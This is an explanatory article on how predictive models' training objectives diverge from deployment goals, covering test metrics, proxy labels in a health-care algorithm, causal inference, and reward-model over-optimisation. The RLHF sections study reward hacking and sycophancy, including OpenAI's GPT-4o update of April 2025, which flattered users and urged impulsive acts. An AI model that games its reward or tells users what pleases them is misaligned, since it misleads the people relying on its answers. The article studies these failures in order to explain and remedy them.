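# Gaps between what predictive models are trained for and what they are used for

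## What training optimises and what a test score shows

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something its user does not yet know. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. The people who build a model mostly judge it by how closely its estimates match records of what happened. The people who use it have a deployment goal, a result they want from using it, such as fewer deaths or fewer bad loans. A model that meets one of these standards often meets the other, but not always. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper on automated decisions in public institutions, that some systems predict well on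 their training data but fail to improve health, schooling or job prospects for the people they make predictions about.

### Examples, labels and loss

Most predictive models in practical use come from supervised learning. Each training example pairs inputs x (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and past illnesses) with a label y, the recorded answer (died within 30 days, or did not). The model f turns the inputs into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ turns the prediction and the label into a number that grows as the two disagree. For probabilities, a common choice is the log loss. If the patient died, the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of death, so a prediction of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 and a prediction of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the average loss over the examples as small as possible.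 That average is the training objective, often called "the loss".

A model could reach a low loss by memorising its examples. Builders therefore keep some examples out of training, usually a random selection, and measure the error on those. This is the held-out test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write its result as the empirical error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

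an average over the n held-out examples. What the builder wants to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. Three conditions together justify the step from the first to the second: the test examples are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers does the rest.

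Ranking models by their scores on test data requires no theory of how they work, which is a large part of the method's appeal. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this "one simple trick", in which builders may do whatever they like with the training data and the resulting models are ranked on the test data.

### AUC and calibration on ten patients

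An average loss is hard to interpret on its own, so medical papers usually report other statistics calculated from the same predictions and labels. For example, a model might be tested on ten patients, four of whom died.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
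| Died | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The AUC (medical papers also write AUROC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Four patients who died and six who survived make 24 pairs. A and B score higher than all six survivors, D scores higher than five and G scores higher than three. The model orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

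Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The five patients with the highest predicted risks had an average prediction of 0.60, and three of them died. The other five had an average of 0.20, and one died. The model appears well calibrated on these ten patients, but the sample is too small to be sure.

A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Dividing every prediction in the table by 100 keeps the order the same, so the AUC is still 0.83, but the predictions now add up to 0.04 deaths where four occurred. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its outputs by 100 does not change the AUC, but a doctor who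 followed them would advise a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive surgery she needs. The error does affect a loss such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which rises from 0.16 to 0.40 for the ten patients in the table.

The current ADNEX model has a mild version of this fault. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, it reached an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more cancers occurred than it predicted.

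Van Calster and colleagues hold that a good AUC and good calibration cannot establish whether a hospital should use the model. They recommend also measuring net benefit, which takes into account how much harm each kind of mistake does, a judgement that comes from outside the data. Guidance often sets the threshold for advanced surgery at a predicted risk of 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary operations for every cancer properly operated on. Using ADNEX at that threshold would send 414 women with cancer and 164 without it to advanced surgery, for a net benefit of (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.443. Sending all 894 women to advanced surgery gives (434 − 460/9)/894, or 0.428. The difference is equivalent to 1.4 more properly treated cancers per hundred women. That gain is worth having, but it can't be inferred from the model's AUC of 0.91.

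### Why the same score can serve a goal differently

Net benefit is still calculated as if surgery helped every woman with cancer equally. Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe effects that differ between patients. For a given patient and treatment, Y(0) is what would happen without the treatment and Y(1) is what would happen with it. The difference between them is the treatment's effect on that patient, which nobody observes because each patient either gets the treatment or does not.

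A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each case, such as "operate when the predicted risk is 10% or more". Predictions affect patients only through some policy, written or unwritten. A held-out test cannot score a policy the way it scores a predictor. As Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, the records contain no outcomes for decisions that nobody took.

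With these terms, the central argument about the gap between training and use is short.

1. A test score depends only on a model's predictions and on the recorded labels from one data source.
2. How well a model serves a deployment goal also depends on what the labels mean, what causes what, how conditions change, and what the model's own use does.
3. Two models can therefore have the same test score and serve the goal differently.

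The ten patients are an example. Suppose none of them received a certain treatment, so the table records Y(0) for everyone. A second model makes the same predictions as the first, except that it swaps those for A and D, giving A 0.50 and D 0.80. Because A and D both died, the two models have the same pairs of predictions and labels, so their loss, AUC, calibration and any other statistic computed from those pairs are identical. Now suppose the hospital has enough of the treatment for one patient and gives it to whoever has the highest predicted risk. If the treatment would have saved D and done nothing for A, the first model leads to four deaths and the second to three. The two models would still score the same on a test of ten thousand patients in the same proportions.

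Mansouri and Arai (2026) generalise the argument in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. A benchmark (a shared test for comparing models) records evidence about each candidate. That evidence determines the right action only if any two candidates with the same evidence require the same action. If they require different actions, any statistic computed from that evidence alone still takes the same value for both, so determining the right action for each requires a new measurement or an added assumption.

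How much this matters varies widely. One of Mansouri and Arai's cases is Tox21, a public collection of laboratory toxicity tests on chemicals. They treated seven of the tests as the evidence and an eighth as the thing to decide, and put the ambiguous share at 97.9%. That figure overstates the problem, because a single exception makes a whole group of look-alike chemicals ambiguous. A rule that followed the majority in each group was wrong about only 1.19% of new chemicals. In JARVIS, a materials database, the evidence was a model's prediction of one property (formation energy) and the decision depended on another (the band gap, which governs how a material conducts electricity). There a similar majority rule was wrong 20.3% of the time, which is unsurprising, since one physical property need not determine another. Because the same logical gap led to about one wrong decision in a hundred in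 one case and one in five in the other, anyone who uses the argument against a particular model still has to measure how often that model's use leads to wrong decisions.

### Goals that nobody has written down

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) asks why people want interpretable models (roughly, models a person can understand). Lipton traces the demand to a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which is predictive performance on a test set, and the real consequences of deploying a model. Lipton infers this from people's behaviour. Anyone can compute the common metrics for any model using only its predictions and the true labels. If people have the score and still ask for an interpretation, they presumably want something the score leaves out.

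Lipton's argument rests mostly on three examples. Medical researchers who study smoking and cancer want to find causes, but their model is trained only to reduce error, which it can do using correlations alone. An online shop wants to make good recommendations next month, but new products arrive and tastes change, so last month's data no longer represent its customers. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity looks easy to express as a number. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that if people could write such goals as functions, they might just put them into the training objective and consider the problem solved.

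These problems have different causes. "Legal" and "ethical" are hard to define with a formula. Potential outcomes define "smoking causes cancer" exactly, but the data that would settle the claim are missing. The shop's goal may be as simple as next month's sales, but next month has not happened yet. Lipton's inference from the demand for interpretability to a hidden goal is also weaker than it looks because, as Lipton notes, a person may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose.

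In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location from several sensors, where engineers can calculate the margin of error and take it into account. Small samples create the same kind of uncertainty in test scores. The ADNEX study, for example, reports a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for its AUC. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, and the resulting error can't be given a margin. For example, a clinical system may be optimised to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the pills. Testing it on more patients would narrow the interval around its score but wouldn't correct that omission.

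Their list of incomplete problems also includes safety, because nobody can enumerate every situation in which a complex system might fail, and fairness, because a builder may protect the groups that came to mind and miss others. They think that sorting letters by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions need no explanation, because either mistakes do little harm or long use has already shown that the system works. On this view, the case for explanation depends on the stakes and track record of each application, and an opaque model with a long record of good results in actual use would not need to be explained.

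### When a score supports a decision

Educational testing has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because schools and employers use exam results for purposes that the exam does not directly measure. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply its methods to machine learning. They start from the idea that validity depends on both the test and the claim someone draws from the score. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. For example, a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably do textbook linear algebra, but the same result is much weaker evidence that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning.

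According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a held-out test that meets the three conditions supports conclusions only about new examples from the same source. Conclusions about other datasets, or about a task in general, need further conditions, and there can be good evidence that these hold. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original procedure, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. An engineer could therefore have used the original scores to choose between two models, but not to promise a customer a specific error rate on the new pictures.

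Three conditions from the testing theorist Michael Kane apply to the conclusion that someone should act on a score. The decision rule has to reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat the relevant subgroups fairly, and avoid undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules. A held-out test checks none of them. A score can therefore be a sound measurement without being a sufficient reason to use the model, and it remains sound even if the model is put to a bad use.

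*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) turns this into the causal question of how much introducing a predictive system changes an outcome that people care about. The prediction affects the outcome through a decision, usually a person's, so even an accurate prediction may not improve the outcome. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so its accuracy hardly mattered. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

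### A separate claim about explanations

Although accuracy is insufficient, the claim that people need explanations requires separate evidence that an explanation supplies the missing information and does so better than the alternatives. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make gaps in a problem's formulation visible. The Georgia State trial is another, and so is measuring the missing quantity directly, as Mansouri and Arai did with the JARVIS materials. They looked up the actual band gap whenever the benchmark evidence left the decision open, and false decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128% without anyone explaining a model. But the evidence left more than 97% of the decisions open, so the method is worthwhile only where a measurement costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision.

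## Labels that stand in for the goal

A held-out test compares predictions with recorded labels, so it can't detect labels that record the wrong thing. Labels often do, because what people care about is hard or impossible to record, while something similar is already in a database. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of the thing that matters, such as medical spending in place of illness, or a user's thumbs-up in place of good advice. Specialists in testing use the term "construct validity" for whether a measurement captures the concept it is used to measure.

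### Random noise and systematic gaps

Nearly every label contains some error, and much of it does little harm. Write the recorded label as Y′ = Y + S, where Y is the true quantity and S is the error. A model trained to minimise squared error on enough data approaches the average label for each set of inputs X:

E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] + E[S | X].

If S is random noise that averages zero for all inputs, the last term vanishes and the model approaches the right answer as it gets more data. If the average of S differs between kinds of people, the term remains and more data brings the model closer to the wrong answer.

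Collecting more records averages out random errors in a label but doesn't remove a consistent bias. Suppose every patient in two towns needs ten days of care a year. In the first town, patients receive all ten days, but clerks make random recording errors with a standard deviation of two days. The average of 100 records will typically be off by 0.2 days, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. In the second town, the clerks make no errors, but the hospital is so far away that patients receive only seven days of care. The average of 10,000 records is still three days below what patients need. The labels in a held-out test have the same gap, so the test favours a model that predicts seven days for the second town over one that predicts ten.

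A gap between the label and the goal does more harm when it varies among the cases being compared than when it is the same for all of them. If patients in both towns received three days too few, the predictions would all be too low, but a hospital that helped the neediest people first would still choose the right ones.

### Medical spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used tools. Its inputs come from a year of insurance claims and include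 age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers obtained the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

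At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the score predicted spending, its label, almost equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared predictions only with the label would have found little wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

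Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the model predicted their bills correctly but underestimated how ill they were. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known about when the scores were calculated.

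Their experiments with other labels better show what a working model could do. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on the third of the data they had held out. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

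| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and none does very badly on the others. Measured by costs alone, switching the training label to chronic conditions brings a moderate loss. But the switch also nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group accounts for 41% more of the chronic illness.

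Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and by the study's test the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9%.

### How extra inputs can make a model worse

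Adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Model builders usually include every input they have because they expect training to filter out the useless ones, but this reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy.

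The causal reasoning about arrest as a proxy for crime also applies to medical bills as a proxy for illness. If two patients had equal bills last year, but one lives next to a hospital and the other lives two hours away, the nearby patient was probably less ill, because people who live nearby see doctors more readily. Illness tends to last, so the nearby patient will probably be healthier next year too, but will still see doctors more readily and will probably have the higher bill. A model trained to predict bills, with patients' locations among its inputs, will therefore rank the healthier patient higher.

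Last year's bill is a collider, a variable with two separate causes (here illness and access to care). Among people with the same bill, sicker people tend to have less access to care, even if illness and access are unrelated in the population as a whole.

The effect can be large. In the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the main links between them have a strength of 0.4. Translated into medical terms, and assuming that access has no effect on illness, their equations give these results:

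| Inputs | Squared error on next year's bill | Squared error on next year's illness | Correlation with next year's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's bill | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Last year's bill and access to care | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.03 |

Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1. Adding access makes the model clearly better at predicting bills, but its predictions of illness become worse than simply predicting the average.

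The general rule is that a model is better without the extra input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the predictions are linear in that input. A companion result confirms the usual advice that more information doesn't hurt when the label's error is random noise, independent of the inputs. The rule is hard to check in practice because it requires knowing how the input relates to the true outcome, and usually nobody has recorded that outcome.

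The health-cost data are an exception, since they contain both spending and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy, to train two models to predict future costs. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, while the smaller had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The test removed 22 inputs at once, so it doesn't establish which ones made the larger model perform worse or whether the collider effect was responsible. It does show that removing inputs can partly make up for a bad label when a builder has no better one.

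### Human approval in place of a good answer

The health algorithm only scored the patients it was given, so its errors did not grow. Chat assistants add a further problem because they are trained to produce responses that a model of the label scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference in scores into a probability that people prefer y to another answer, y′:

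P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the log loss on the recorded choices. Developers then test the reward model on held-out pairs. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, which would be about 50% for random guessing.

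The finished reward model has two common uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the assistant drifts from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. The simpler method, best-of-N, draws N answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

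Both methods tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example:

| Answer | How often the assistant gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model scores the bad answer too highly, but a test would rarely reveal this because the answer is rare. If the test draws pairs of different answers at the rates in the table, the reward model's accuracy is 92%. Best-of-N raises average quality from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because with four draws the good answer usually appears and the bad one usually doesn't. With a hundred draws, the bad answer appears 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.47 even as the reward model's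 scores keep rising.

This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. It happens only when the reward model overrates some answers more than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if the error were the same for every answer, best-of-N would choose the same answers as it would with the true scores. The paper also cites work in which imperfect reward models produced other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline, so over-optimisation is common but not inevitable.

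### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation in real assistants requires knowing the true quality of every answer. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem by using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its preference labels and optimised against those. The fixed model's score, which stood in for true quality, first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, then levelled off or fell.

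Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment to measure the benefit of training on more comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) supplied the true scores. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true score reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, although a plain logarithm did almost as well. Both curves rise slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

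They also replaced the labels with random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The trend remained, as expected of random noise. But every label, noisy or not, came from the same model that defined the truth, so the experiment measures only the effect of scarce and noisy data. It can't show what happens when raters consistently prefer the wrong kind of answer.

Two common remedies for over-optimisation have limits. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation still occurs when developers train the assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

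### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy is an incomplete guide to a reward model's usefulness, because even a model that orders every answer correctly can train an assistant slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through the spread of the scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for answers that the assistant is currently likely to give. A reward model that scores three such answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 may have them in perfect order, but each training step will barely change the assistant. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum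 time ten times longer.

They tested the idea on an assistant with 2.8 billion parameters, again with an existing reward model supplying the true scores. They trained five reward models and added an artificial one that ranked all answers in the true order, for an accuracy of 100%, but gave them scores that were closer together. The assistant improved much more slowly with the artificial model than with reward models whose accuracy on the assistant's own answers was at most 66%. Over the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the true score faster than training on the true score itself.

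After one pass, the improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the assistant's own answers. The negative correlation isn't a general rule, because the comparison included a reward model built to be accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models compared. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Best-of-N uses only the order of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

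Their results also bear on which pairs to hold out for testing. The reward model trained entirely on answers from other sources correctly ordered 76% of pairs of such answers, but only 59% of pairs written by the assistant it was meant to train, and it worked poorly for training that assistant. In a further experiment with publicly available reward models, the best one depended on the assistant, so no single ranking could have been right for every assistant.

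### Agreement with the user

Human raters consistently prefer some kinds of bad answer. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false.

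Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference reaches the assistant. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the assistant's answers that agree with it before training. For light optimisation of strength β, the share changes by approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

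Training makes agreement more common if the reward model scores it higher on average than correction, and less common if the reverse is true. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the assistant almost always corrects the mistake, so training changes such an assistant little. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may make agreement more common even if correction scores higher on average.

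To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because corrections scored higher on most questions, a test that averaged over all of them could easily miss the large minority where agreement scored higher.

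### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's own count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI issued just after withdrawing the update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

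Before its release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

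The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked an answer at the time. An assistant that had learned to please users would do well on both. The contribution of the thumbs ratings is less clear, because OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

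### Choosing a better label

Choosing a better label can reduce this problem, and it did in the health case. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, while keeping the same data, inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

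A model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes misses people who have the disease but rarely see a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examined this with an American health survey that gave everyone a blood test, whether or not they had sought care. The model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Counting people as diabetic if either a doctor had diagnosed them or the blood test indicated diabetes added many of the missing cases.

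Both repairs depended on someone having already measured something closer to the goal for people the original label had missed. Where that measurement is possible but expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest making it for a small sample, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to test which inputs help. Where it is impossible, as with crimes that nobody reports, they suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs stays the same, though the result is only as reliable as the assumptions.

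Whether chat assistants can be trained on a better label than human approval depends on the task. A proof checker can replace approval in mathematics, and automatic tests can often do so in programming, but nothing comparable exists for advice about a quarrel or a career. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is probably closer to what users need, though a person can be satisfied for years with bad advice. Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the existing reward and subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained assistant as little as possible. However, this method requires software that can recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the assistant may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

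Some goals can't be turned into a label. The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the care management programme, but that benefit, Y(1) − Y(0), never appears in a patient's records, so they used the sickest patients as a substitute.

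## Predicting an illness and finding its causes

Even when a label records exactly what people care about, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, a model that predicts it well may not help doctors prevent it. The model can use any inputs that are correlated with the outcome, but doctors can prevent the outcome only by changing something that causes it.

### A useful predictor with no effect

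Suppose that a quantity Z affects two others, X and Y:

X = Z + noise, Y = Z + separate noise,

where Z and the two noises are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y vary together even though neither affects the other. X and Y each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X therefore has a slope of 1/2. It cuts the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5, so X explains a quarter of the variance in Y. A held-out test would confirm these figures on as many new cases as anyone cared to collect.

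Now suppose a drug raises everyone's X by 2. The model's prediction of Y rises by 1, but Y does not change, because X does not appear in the equation for Y. Statisticians write E[Y | X = x] for the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] for the average after someone sets X to x. Minimising squared error finds the first, which here is x/2, while the second is always 0.

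Measuring Z would solve the problem in this example, because with both X and Z as inputs, the best coefficients are 0 for X and 1 for Z. A rough measurement of Z solves only part of it. If the records contain Z plus independent unit-variance noise, the best coefficients are 1/3 for X and 1/3 for the rough measurement. The coefficient on X falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but its true effect is zero. Health records contain many rough measurements, such as patients' own accounts of how much they drink, so a study that reports adjusting for drinking may have removed only part of the bias from it.

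### Different causes behind the same data

Confounding is only one explanation for a correlation between X and Y. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, each of these three structures produces exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y:

| Structure | How X and Y arise | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 | Effect on X of raising Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z causes both | X = Z + noise, Y = Z + noise (each noise has variance 1) | 0 | 0 |
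| X causes Y | X has variance 2, Y = X/2 + noise (variance 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y causes X | Y has variance 2, X = Y/2 + noise (variance 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

The best predictor and its error are the same in all three cases, so no amount of observational data on X and Y alone can distinguish them. A researcher can test whether X affects Y by setting X with a coin toss. Neither Y nor Z then influences X, so a difference in Y between the two groups beyond what chance would produce means that X affects Y.

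Without an experiment, researchers have to rely on assumptions to identify causes. The most familiar is that a cause comes before its effect. A heart attack in 2020 can't have changed someone's cholesterol in 2010. But a disease may be present for years before a doctor diagnoses it, and timing doesn't rule out a confounder.

Another approach relies on the shape of the noise. Let X and the noise each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + noise. A prediction of Y from X is always off by exactly 1, whatever X is. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right if Y is 2 or −2 and off by 1 if Y is 0. Adding independent noise to a multiple of Y could not produce an error that depends on Y. So if the noise is additive and independent, and there is no confounder, X must be the cause. The method cannot identify the cause if X and the noise are both normally distributed,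 and in medical data all of these assumptions are open to doubt.

A third approach is to find something that changes X and can affect Y only through X. If such a factor raises X by 1, Y rises by 0.5 in the second row of the table and stays the same in the other two. For many traits, the factor can be a gene.

### HDL cholesterol and inherited differences

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol through the blood and deposit it in artery walls, while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles can carry it back to the liver. *CANHEART* reports observational estimates in which an HDL level one standard deviation higher is associated with 0.62 times the odds of a heart attack, and an LDL level one standard deviation higher with 1.54 times the odds. HDL is therefore a good predictor, and its role in removing cholesterol makes a protective effect plausible. But low HDL also tends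 to occur with obesity, high blood pressure and insulin resistance, any of which might explain the association.

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic differences to separate these possibilities. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021) explain in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* that the method treats a genetic variant that changes a risk factor as if someone had assigned that change at random. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene by chance, so people with and without an HDL-raising variant should be alike in other respects. If HDL protects the heart, those with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. The method fails if the variant also affects the heart by another route, which geneticists call pleiotropy.

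Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL in 2012, starting with a variant of LIPG, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, 2.6% of people carried the variant, and it raised HDL by about 0.29 standard deviations with no link to other risk factors. If the observational association were causal, carriers should have had 0.87 times the usual odds of a heart attack (0.62 to the power 0.29). Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, carriers had 0.99 times the usual odds, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.11.

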